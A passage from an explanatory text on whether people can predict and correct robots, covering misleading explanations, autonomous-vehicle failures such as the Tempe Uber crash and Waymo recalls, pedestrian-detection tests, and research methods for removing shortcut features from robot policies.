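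An explanation can also change how a robot seems without telling people anything true about it. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) showed 92 people short videos of two simulated robots playing a complex version of noughts and crosses, and asked them to bet on the winner. In some videos, one robot gave a reason for each move while the other only announced its moves. Both robots chose their moves with the same trained network, and the reasons came from 12 hand-written rules that justified each move after the network had chosen it.

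The two robots were equally good, and viewers correctly did not rate the explaining one as more competent. They did find it livelier and more human-like, which could cause trouble in other settings. *Human Learning about AI* found that people over-used an AI less when the researchers made it seem less human, so a robot that seems more human may encourage people to predict its failures from their own.

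Studies that ask people how well they understand a robot can't detect this problem, because a person may find a robot's behaviour predictable and still predict it wrongly. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024) worked with 1,223 participants to develop a questionnaire that records how predictable and explainable a robot seems. They warn that transparency can lead to too much trust. It is better to measure whether people's predictions improve, as they did with the concept display in the CW-Net studies, although a false explanation swayed people there too.

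An explanation that taught Robot B's supervisor to recognise familiar backgrounds could help her move her 600 interventions to the situations that need them. If an explanation only made her more comfortable, she might step in half as often without getting any better at choosing when. She would then prevent 25 failures instead of 50, leaving 475 unhandled instead of 450.

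## Surprise in deployed robots and what users can be told to expect

The supervisor of Robot B knew exactly how often it failed, yet nine in ten of its failures took her by surprise. An event is surprising when a person's mental model, her working picture of how the machine behaves, made it unlikely. If her model gives an event *e* the probability *q*(*e*), a standard measure of her surprise, in bits, is

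$$S(e) = -\log_2 q(e)$$

An event that a person thought certain scores 0 for surprise, and one she gave a one-in-eight chance scores 3. The score depends on the person as well as the robot, so a sudden stop can surprise a passenger but not the engineer beside her. Surprise also differs from failure, since a supervisor may foresee a failure and a correct action can surprise someone who expected something else.

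### Chance failures and mismatches

Suppose random noise in the pottery arm's camera makes it discard 1% of good cups, and the supervisor knows this rate. Each mistake carries 6.6 bits of surprise, but mistakes are rare, so her average surprise is only 0.08 bits per cup. Over a year of 10,000 good cups, she can expect about 100 mistakes, and seldom fewer than 80 or more than 120.

Now suppose the arm judges cups by their trays, and one delivery in the year brings 100 sound cups on blue trays. The arm again makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cups, but all in one morning. Each mistake carries 6.6 bits of surprise until she revises her model, and the same will happen whenever such a delivery arrives.

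The two arms have the same yearly error rate, but after a mistake, the noisy arm has a 1% chance of getting the next sound cup wrong, while the arm that goes by the trays will certainly get the next cup from that delivery wrong. Repeating the situation is therefore a quick way to tell a chance failure from a mismatch, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. The Motional car stopped repeatedly at the traffic cone, yet the cone turned out not to be necessary for it to stop.

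### Clothing that drivers notice

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested whether clothing affects cars that brake automatically for pedestrians. Its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports trials of three 2023 models at 25 mph. An adult-sized dummy crossed the car's path in one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the federally recommended 20 lux.

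The table shows how much of its speed each car lost on average with its headlights on low beam. The three figures in each cell are for no lighting, 10 lux and 20 lux.

| Car | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0%, 9%, 39% | 0%, 95%, 62% | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30%, 31%, 84% | 38%, 33%, 32% | 53%, 58%, 62% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
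| Subaru Forester | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 100%, 100% | 100%, 82%, 100% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one. David Kidd, who led the study, explains that moving strips on the joints let human drivers quickly recognise the pattern as a person. The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all when the dummy wore these strips.

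This is a counterfactual test, since the researchers changed the dummy's clothing and kept its path and the car's speed the same. It shows that clothing affects whether the Honda and the Mazda brake, but not which property of the strips is responsible. Kidd says the strips "probably confounded their sensors", and IIHS states that the reason isn't clear. Engineers may have written some of these systems' rules by hand, so the result is not evidence of a shortcut learned from data. The strips also don't explain every failure, because the Honda also failed to slow for black clothing on an unlit road.

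A driver would struggle to find a simple rule in the table. The Honda did better with a white outfit at 10 lux than at 20. On the Mazda, the reflective jacket worked better than black clothing in dim light but worse in the brightest light. Published ratings wouldn't have helped much either. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in an earlier night-time test, in which the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers.

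### What official records establish

The IIHS results come from a test track. Official investigations cover failures on public roads, though few of them identify the feature responsible.

In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian.

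Each time the software changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or move along the neighbouring lane. Even with the right label, it would not have predicted by default that she would cross, because it did that only for pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only from her movement, which required keeping the same label long enough. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. A design rule then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

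Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The car's sensors had therefore detected the pedestrian well before it needed to start braking.

The features behind the wrong predictions are known in this case because engineers had designed them and could describe them to the investigators. The predictions depended on whether a pedestrian was near a crosswalk and whether the label had stayed the same, neither of which would matter much to a driver looking at a woman halfway across the road. The records don't establish why the label kept changing, and that may have depended on features the software had learned. Uber later told the investigators that its revised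 software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. That supports blaming the software rather than the sensors, but it doesn't single out one feature because Uber had changed several things at once.

The cause is less certain in a 2025 case. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled the software in 3,067 cars because some of them stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the fault in a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software is designed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus.

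On this account, the car used a feature that drivers also consider relevant, but gave it weight when the law requires drivers to ignore it. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a year later the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Its explanation may be right about the early incidents, but the cause of the later ones was still unknown when the inquiry opened.

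Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs announcing closed ramps, five on the same day. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane, all on 18 May. The filing doesn't settle on one cause, attributing the fault to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

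Those are different faults, because in one the software registers the roadworks but gives them too little weight, and in the other it doesn't register them. The update addressed both, so it would not have shown which was responsible even if it had fully worked. It did not fully solve the problem, and by November 2026 California had barred the cars from its freeways over a series of such incidents and Waymo had suspended freeway driving across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

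The dates are still informative because independent chance failures would rarely produce seven similar mistakes in one region in one day. Cars that run the same software will tend to respond alike to the same closure, so a mismatch can affect many of them at once.

### Late interventions and misplaced cues

A supervisor who expects a robot to respond will wait for it to do so. If the robot doesn't use the feature she has noticed, she finds out only when the usual response doesn't come, and by then she has lost part of the time she needed to act.

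The Tempe crash shows how little time an operator can have to intervene. On that road surface, full braking could have stopped the car in about 21 metres, or 1.1 seconds of travel. An operator who needed 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and react would have had to start reacting 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was not yet slowing. It began to slow 1.5 seconds before impact for a planned right turn, which an operator might have mistaken for braking for the pedestrian. The software gave no alert when it began holding back the brakes, and its first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the collision.

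The operator was looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also called such distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent it. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, which could easily make close attention seem unnecessary.

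Bystanders are in a worse position, because they have no controls or training. A road worker wears reflective strips so that drivers will notice her, and may step into the road more confidently as a result. A child crosses in front of a school bus because its lights are flashing. In one incident the Austin school district recorded, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

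Another Waymo recall, covering 4,488 cars, followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A human driver told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a van passes between them. The software seems to have responded only to an officer it could currently detect, but this is an inference from one collision, not a test result.

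It is seldom clear how much a bystander relied on a cue. In the Tempe case, investigators could not tell whether the pedestrian misjudged the car's approach or assumed it would brake, and they thought drugs might have impaired her judgement.

### Stated operating conditions

The usual way to tell people what to expect from a robot is to state the conditions it is meant to work in. In US guidance on automated vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain, and they cover speed range, road types, geographical area and environmental conditions.

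Uber had such limits in Tempe. Its cars could drive themselves by day or night at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, and in most weather but not heavy rain or snow. The crash happened on a dry, lit urban road at a permitted speed, so it fell within every limit. Engineers base limits like these on the conditions they think of, so a feature nobody has noticed won't be included. Uber knew about jaywalkers and trained its operators to expect them, but its limits still allowed the cars on roads where people crossed between crosswalks.

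Operating limits can still help before anyone has fixed a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that detected a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slowed but did not always stop. According to the report, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy. Flooding usually follows heavy rain, so the company could avoid most of the danger by watching the weather. The suspension of freeway driving worked the same way but was more disruptive, since it ended every freeway trip to prevent the few that would have met a closed lane. Both limits applied to the company's own operations, so passengers didn't have to remember anything.

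### Lowering expectations

People form expectations of a robot before they read any list of conditions. *Warning*, a study of how robots' design affects people, notes that newcomers judge a robot by its appearance and superficial actions. For example, they may expect a human-shaped robot to hold a conversation. The study calls the gap between such expectations and the robot's real abilities an expectation discrepancy.

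Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, tested whether a description could adjust these expectations. They gave 24 people either high or low expectations of a robot pet, either Pleo (a toy dinosaur) or AIBO (Sony's robot dog). The descriptions changed people's initial beliefs. Those given low expectations were less disappointed afterwards and rated the robot as more competent.

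The experiment was very small, and it measured disappointment and opinions, not whether people could predict what the robot would do. Lowering people's overall expectations doesn't tell them where a robot will fail, so it would not help Robot B's supervisor choose when to step in. Expectations can also be too low. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues point out in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that people then expect the robot to be useless and miss out on what it could have done for them.

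### Showing people the critical states

More specific information might help a supervisor choose when to step in. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing users how a policy acts in the few situations where its choice matters most. On an empty highway, a car can drive slightly faster or slower with little effect. If the car ahead brakes hard, most actions lead to a crash. They define the critical states of a policy π as

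$$C_\pi = \Big\{\, s \;:\; \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q^\pi(s,a) > t \,\Big\}$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the future reward the trained system predicts if it takes action *a* in state *s*, |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *t* is a threshold. With four actions, the predicted rewards on the empty road might be 10, 10, 9 and 9, so the best action beats the average by 0.5. Behind the braking car they might be 10, −30, −30 and −30, so the best action beats the average by 30.

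A robot's critical states depend on its own predictions, so they may differ from the ones a person would choose. A car might treat an empty crosswalk as critical, or fail to treat a pedestrian far from any crosswalk that way. Huang and colleagues use both examples, and the second closely resembles the Tempe crash. A user who noticed that the car didn't treat such pedestrians as critical could refuse to ride, or could be ready to take over when someone crosses away from a crosswalk.

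In their first experiment, 72 people saw sets of critical states for a Pong policy, which the researchers had constructed to contain at most one error, or read only that the policy won 95% of the time. People trusted the policy much less if they saw it take a wrong action in a critical state. Leaving out a critical state, or including one that shouldn't have been critical, did not significantly lower their ratings. People were therefore good at spotting a visible mistake but poor at noticing that something was missing, as a user in the crosswalk example would have to. Even among those who saw a correct set, almost half chose to take over in the states they had just seen the policy handle.

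The second experiment used two trained policies for a simulated highway. One crashed once per 700 steps on average and the other once per 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. Sixty people saw each policy's ten representative critical states, a minute of its driving, or its actions in randomly chosen states. Only those who saw critical states took control significantly more often from the second policy than from the first. They also rated the second policy as less trustworthy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

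This is encouraging, because nearly equal crash rates would have given people little reason to prefer either policy. But people who saw the critical states also took control from both policies less often than the other groups did, which could be a mistake with the worse policy.

The method also shows what a policy does but not which feature it uses. Huang and colleagues picked critical states from 10,000 steps of the policy's own driving. If they had done the same with the pottery arm in the old workshop, users would have seen it discard cracked cups on blue trays, and would have approved. The researchers leave open whether to trust a policy that performs well but has odd critical states, though they suspect it will fail somewhere outside its training.

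### Teaching through mistakes

People might learn a robot's policy better by practising than by watching. In mathematics lessons, pupils who explain and correct a wrong answer tend to remember the method longer. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried this approach with two simulated robots on small grids. One was a taxi that had to deliver a package, with a penalty for every move and a further penalty for crossing mud. To stop people from relying on what they knew about mud, the screen showed it as plain yellow squares.

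All 39 participants watched the robots take their best routes and then practised on new grids. One group predicted the route, and another also explained its predictions in writing. The third group saw a wrong route, chosen because earlier participants had often made that mistake, and had to explain and correct it. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 returned for another a day or so later.

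The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The method made no significant difference to how well people predicted the robots' routes on either test. Between the two tests, the groups that wrote explanations improved slightly while the other got worse, but this could easily be chance because only 8 to 12 people were left in each group. The abstract's claim that wrong examples and explanations improve retention is stronger than these results support.

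Most participants who had to write explanations reasoned about what each square cost the robot instead of copying earlier routes, and those who did generally predicted better. This is some evidence that people look for the features behind a robot's behaviour when they have to explain it. It may also be that people who are good at the task reason this way.

### When the maker doesn't know either

Narayan could choose useful lessons because the robots' costs were known exactly, but the maker of a robot that learned its own features may not have that information.

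A warning can still describe the situations in which failures happen. Suppose a robot fails in 500 of 10,000 situations, and 400 of those failures occur in the 1,000 situations with dim light. A supervisor who takes over whenever the light is dim will prevent one failure for every 2.5 interventions, compared with one for every 20 if she takes over at random. She doesn't need to know why dim light matters. Similarly, the IIHS results give the owner of either failing car a good reason to watch for road workers at night, even though nobody has explained them.

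Such a warning is reliable only while the situation it names and the hidden feature occur together. If the robot fails because of glare from a lamp that has so far been on only in dim light, it will also fail when someone switches the lamp on at noon, and the supervisor will be less alert because the warning mentioned only dim light. The warning, like the robot, relied on something that merely accompanied the cause. "The system may not detect all pedestrians" avoids this problem because it covers every situation, but for the same reason it doesn't help anyone decide when to take over.

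Testing can improve a warning by separating the factors. The IIHS study found that reflective strips cause trouble and that a reflective jacket doesn't always. Testing more outfits could show whether the problem is the brightness of the strips, their position or their movement. But someone has to think of testing clothing, and warnings based on incidents come only after people have been at risk.

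Warnings to users also don't reach the bystanders a robot may endanger. A Honda owner can read a warning about reflective strips, but a road worker can't tell which system is in an approaching car, and removing the strips from her clothing would make her harder for human drivers to see. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, therefore puts the responsibility on manufacturers, arguing that pedestrian detection has to work with the safety clothing people already wear.

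## Whether a robot's features should be made to match people's

A manufacturer could satisfy Harkey by teaching its cars to recognise road workers as drivers do, from the moving strips on their joints, or by leaving the cars' existing features alone and testing until the cars stop for workers in every outfit. Researchers disagree about whether good results are enough or whether engineers should also make a robot's features more like people's.

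### The case for a match

Bobu and colleagues argue that people are the ultimate judges of a robot's work, so engineers should train the robot to match people's features as well as to do the task. A person judges the robot by the features that matter to her. If the robot has no feature corresponding to one of them, more training won't teach it to satisfy her. In their example, a cleaning robot is rewarded for the amount of dust it collects off the floor, so its best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. The owner also cares about covering the whole house and not adding dust, but the reward includes neither feature.

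They also expect a match to help when the surroundings change. A robot that ignores what people ignore has fewer shortcuts that could fail.

Bobu and colleagues also argue that matched features should let a person teach the robot with less effort and understand its explanations. A person's demonstrations and corrections reflect her own features, but the robot interprets them through its own, as when the woman pushed the arm away from herself and the robot learned to move closer to the table. After reviewing over 100 papers, they conclude that better-structured representations match people better and perform better, but always take more human effort to build.

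Most of these reasons require only that the robot's features include everything people care about. The argument about changed surroundings also requires that the robot use no other features, and critics mainly object to this second requirement.

### Predictive features that people can't see

Some features that mean nothing to people are good predictors. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered ordinary photographs in this way and gave each one the label of the false class, so the labels looked wrong to people. A new network trained on these photographs did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It could only have learned this from the patterns people can't see, so those patterns must also occur in real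 photographs of cats.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) qualified the result, finding that such patterns helped networks that learned from labels but were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. Features that people can see were useful to all of these networks.

Neither result settles which features a robot should use. Ilyas and colleagues called a feature predictive if it worked on new photographs of the same sort, and by that test the tray in the old workshop was predictive. A car's radar is a better example for the critics, because it measures what braking depends on even though people have no such sense. So whether people use a feature matters less than whether it will still predict the right action where the robot works.

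Restricting a robot to human features might also limit its performance. Kim and colleagues point out that a background pattern may be a misleading cue in one setting and part of the task in another, so training a robot to ignore backgrounds could remove something it needs. A strict concept bottleneck can also remove useful information, as when the pottery arm had only a yes or no for cracks and got 80 cups right instead of 100. This objection doesn't apply to a robot that has all of people's features and others as well.

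### Whether the gap closes by itself

Teaching robots human features would be unnecessary if better networks acquired them anyway. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even across images and text, because the networks all model the same world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people. If brains share the representation that networks converge on, whatever makes networks' representations more alike should also make them more similar to brain activity.

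One common test of how similar two networks are is to run the same items through both and compare which items each network places closest together. Suppose the items are photographs of 1,000 cups. If four of a cup's ten nearest cups are the same in both networks, the overlap for that cup is 0.4. Chance alone would give about 0.01. The average overlap across all the cups measures how similar the two networks are.

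Researchers have since narrowed the claim. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) explains that making a network deeper or wider can by itself raise similarity scores, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) introduced a correction for this. Networks still agreed about near neighbours after the correction, so they may converge at least on which things are close to each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes that reading, arguing that the measures that held up differ from the others in more than scale, because some measures compare which items are related and others compare exact geometry.

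*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The models' representations were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches a decision. They were also most alike on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, so much of the similarity came from a shared architecture.

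Even strong convergence would show only that networks represent the same features, not that they use them. Networks could also converge on a shortcut if it was present in all their training data.

Evidence from robots gives little support for waiting for more capable models to fix the mismatch. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models (VLAs) on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. When the viewpoints differed most, π0 and π0.5 did the task associated with the viewpoint, instead of the right one, in at least 99% of runs. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did this, although it completed the right task in only 10% of runs. A version of SmolVLA built around Qwen2.5-VL, the backbone with the best general benchmark scores, often followed the viewpoint, so better general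 vision and language skills did not prevent the error.

### A long safety record

Someone might accept that a robot's features are strange and ask only whether it hurts people. Driverless cars have now driven enough to answer that for some conditions. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. Its estimates imply that its cars were in about 183 injury crashes over that distance, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have been in. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are about 3 for Waymo's cars and 58 for human drivers.

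Waymo compiles these figures itself, from crash reports that the US regulator requires and police records of human crashes. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly one third of injury crashes that people don't report. Separately, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places and years, leaving out duplicate reports and scrapes that nobody would report to the police. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Both analyses depend on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies don't publish.

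For someone choosing between a Waymo car and an average driver on a Phoenix street, the crash record is much more informative than any list of features. No inspection of a network offers comparable evidence. Even GroundFscore, one of the better measures, has a track record only on variants of one policy.

But a record like this comes too late to inform the decision to release a robot. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, concluded that test-driving alone can't establish a car's safety before its release. Human drivers in the US caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and by the rule of 3/*p*, showing that a car does no worse takes about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles every three months and could drive that far in a year and a half, but only because it already carries the public. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité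 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company still has too few miles to report deaths separately.

The record also excludes freeways, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars stay on roads the company has already mapped. Millions of good miles on city streets did not reveal that the cars would drive into closed freeway lanes.

Crash counts also leave out mistakes that don't cause a crash. Waymo's recall over construction zones included closed ramps in Phoenix, yet according to the Arizona news report *Data*, the regulator's crash data showed no incidents there related to freeway construction. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't count either, unless the car hits someone. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Phil Koopman, a car-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University,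 similarly complains that overall figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases.

The crash record also combines many versions of the software, and an update can introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Waymo uses tests and a written safety argument to decide whether a new version is ready for release, and uses the crash figures as a check afterwards.

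### Asking people what shouldn't matter

Researchers have also tried to change robots' features directly, with varying amounts of human help. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, ask the user which changes the robot should ignore. They imagine a robot that learned in a factory to fetch ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. She can see that it failed but probably not why, so she demonstrates once what she wanted. The system then edits the image of the scene, changing concepts such as material or colour, until the robot's existing policy produces nearly the same actions as hers. It looks for the smallest edit that works:

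$$\min_{\text{edits}} \;(\text{number of concepts changed}) \quad\text{such that}\quad |a^{\text{edited}}_t - a^{\text{owner}}_t| < \epsilon \;\text{ at every moment } t$$

If changing the mug to ceramic is enough, the system asks her whether the material should matter. If she says no, it copies her demonstration with every other material and trains the policy on the copies. In one of the simulated environments, objects come in 81 colours, so a single answer that colour doesn't matter can turn one demonstration into 81.

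People needed this help. In a pilot, none of the five participants did better than chance at working out what had made a simulated robot fail. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 answers about 12 tasks, and they identified the cause significantly more often when they saw the edited version. Their better answers also made the later training more efficient. When the task depended on the concept, as in "go to the blue object", they correctly said so 79% of the time. The other 21% of answers could have taught the robot to ignore something that mattered.

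This method brings the robot closer to its user's idea of what is relevant and makes it more robust to changes she says don't matter. She has to give one demonstration and one answer per failure. However, the system had a list of the concepts that could vary, and in the study a program supplied the demonstrations. A slight tilt of the camera would not be on such a list, so the system's questions to the user would not reveal it.

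### Teaching features by movement and preference

If a robot lacks a feature, someone has to teach it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), Bobu and colleagues had a person move the robot's arm from a place where a feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is absent. The robot then learned a function whose value falls along that path. Features that people taught one at a time did well in the earlier comparison, except when the features were noisy. The person has to know which features are missing and teach each one separately.

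Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, point out that such methods work with simple readings like positions, but not with camera images. They wanted robots to learn preferences that are hard to put into words, such as picking up a bag of chips by its edges to avoid crushing the chips. The usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people rank pairs of attempts, trains a reward to reproduce the rankings, and trains the policy on that reward. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

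Tian and colleagues used the rankings only to adjust the network that turns images into features. A person ranks three videos, *i*, *j* and *k*, from best to worst. Training then adjusts the features to make this probability high:

$$P(j \text{ is closer to } i \text{ than } k \text{ is}) = \frac{e^{-d(i,j)}}{e^{-d(i,j)}+e^{-d(i,k)}}$$

Here *d* is the distance between the features of two videos. If the distances are 1 and 3, the probability is 0.88. If the features placed the worst video nearer to the best one than the other video, the probability would fall below a half, and training would change the features. The system can then score any new movement by how closely its features match those of the preferred videos, and use the scores to generate more rankings without asking anyone.

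With 20 real human rankings, this method trained policies for three tasks on a real arm, including the one with the bag of chips. It needed a fifth as many human rankings as the usual approach. The robot's behaviour became closer to what the user wanted, and in simulation the method also worked despite visual distractions. However, the features that better match people's are in the network that scores the movements, so only a swap test could show whether the policy itself uses them.

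### Training shortcuts away

Three methods from 2026 aim to remove shortcuts from VLAs. Liu and colleagues express in a formula why more demonstrations of the same kind don't help. Let *d* be the decision, *e* the evidence it should depend on and *s* the shortcut. What the evidence adds once the policy has the shortcut is

$$I(d;e\mid s) = I(d;e) - \mathcal{R}$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the information about the decision that the shortcut duplicates. In the old pottery workshop, the crack carried one bit about the decision and the tray duplicated all of it, leaving zero however many demonstrations there were. If the workshop had put a random tenth of its cups on the wrong tray during the demonstrations, the crack would have added 0.47 bits, and the policy would have had a reason to use it.

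The PerturBot training method makes similar changes to a robot's data. It inserts decoy objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the arm's path so that the recorded movement stays correct. It also adds detailed captions identifying which object the robot handles and where, along with recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labeled with what the robot actually did.

On a real pick-and-place task, PerturBot raised π0.5's success rate from 42% to 84%. The robot picked a nearby decoy in 20% of trials instead of 68%, and it lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing in 24% instead of 82%. It still used its camera, since it chose the object named in the instruction 90% of the time. With 125 demonstrations, PerturBot did as well as ordinary training with 1,000. This saves people a lot of demonstrating, but the new labels and the captions, which a language model wrote, have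 to match what the robot did. The placement of the decoys also matters, since success fell to 40% when the researchers put them anywhere in the image, including in the arm's path.

Kim and colleagues' method, DILL, changes what the policy learns to predict. They made versions of recorded movements with different viewpoints, backgrounds, camera settings or image quality. One network learned to give the same output for a movement regardless of its appearance, and another to represent only the appearance. They then trained the policy to predict the first network's output for the next few moments and to keep appearance out of its own representation.

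In the test with swapped camera angles, the score for following the shortcut fell from 0.73 to 0.05, and success rose from zero to 58%. On a real robot arm, success on swapped scenes rose from 30% to 80%. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter, which were not among the alterations used in training, success rose from 64% to 82%. The method needs no extra human demonstrations, but engineers have to choose which alterations should make no difference.

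DILL scored 82% on ordinary LIBERO tasks, well below OpenVLA-OFT's 95%. But a control trained on the same altered data without DILL's objectives also scored 82%, so training the policy to ignore appearance did not measurably lower its score on those tasks.

Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier trained to identify the task from the image features. At the same time, the image network is trained to make the classifier fail. The visual signs of the task therefore keep changing, so the policy does better by getting the task from the instruction. The table shows average success rates in simulation before and after scrubbing, with the largest difference between viewpoints.

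| Policy | Success with swapped viewpoints | Did the viewpoint's task instead | Success with familiar viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

Scrubbing improved SmolVLA on both kinds of test, but π0.5's gains came with a large loss in familiar conditions. One of the three π0.5 training runs also still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time, a failure that is not visible in the average. On a real robot, scrubbing raised one policy's success from 0% to 100% when cup colour and background were both misleading, though the researchers trained only one version of that policy.

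After training, new probes could still decode the task from the image features, even though the policies had mostly stopped using the shortcut. An inspector who relied on probes would have missed the improvement.

Scrubbing requires people to provide only a task label for each demonstration. But Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each policy partly by checking success on the swapped scenes, so they already knew which shortcut to look for. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to choose the strength from familiar scenes alone. Gerigk and colleagues also tested only pairs of tasks.

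### Learning from human similarity judgements

People can also teach a network their general sense of which things are alike before it learns any task. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler and colleagues used a large set of judgements in which people picked the odd one out of three images. They trained a teacher network to imitate these choices, then used it to adjust the features of other pretrained vision networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people's judgements and did better on a range of image tasks, including with images unlike those in training. Collecting the judgements took considerable human effort, but the same judgements can be reused for many networks.

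These tests were of vision, not robots, and general similarity differs from relevance to a task. If asked which is the odd one out among a cracked cup, an intact cup and a shoe, almost anyone would pick the shoe. A network that learned from such answers might place the two cups closer together, which would not help the pottery arm tell them apart.

### Who must predict the robot, and where it will work

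The need for a match depends largely on whether anyone has to predict or correct the robot. Perhaps no one has to if the machine is behind a fence. A driverless taxi's passengers do nothing, but road workers and schoolchildren need it to respond to particular cues, which requires far less than a complete match. A supervisor who chooses when to step in needs a closer match.

The other disagreement is about whether testers can sample the conditions of use in advance. If they can, a harmful shortcut will show up as failures in testing, whether or not anyone can identify it. But rare conditions are hard to sample even in a very large record. Suppose a type of road closure comes up once in 10 million miles and a car mishandles 5% of such closures. Over 271 million miles, the car would meet about 27 of them and have a 25% chance of handling them all correctly. If the closure came up once in 100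 million miles, the chance would be 87%.

When a robot can't be tested on a sample of the conditions it will face, the best reason to expect it to succeed is that it uses the factors that determine the right action. The features people use are often a good guide to those factors, but a robot can also detect them with radar, which people lack. Comparing a robot's features with people's is therefore useful mainly for finding and removing shortcuts, and engineers would have no reason to remove a feature that people don't use if it tracks one of those factors.

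Relying on results alone is hardest to justify for a household robot. The manufacturer can't sample every kitchen, and in the glass mug example, the owner is the only person there to correct the robot. It needs at least the features she will use to tell it what went wrong.
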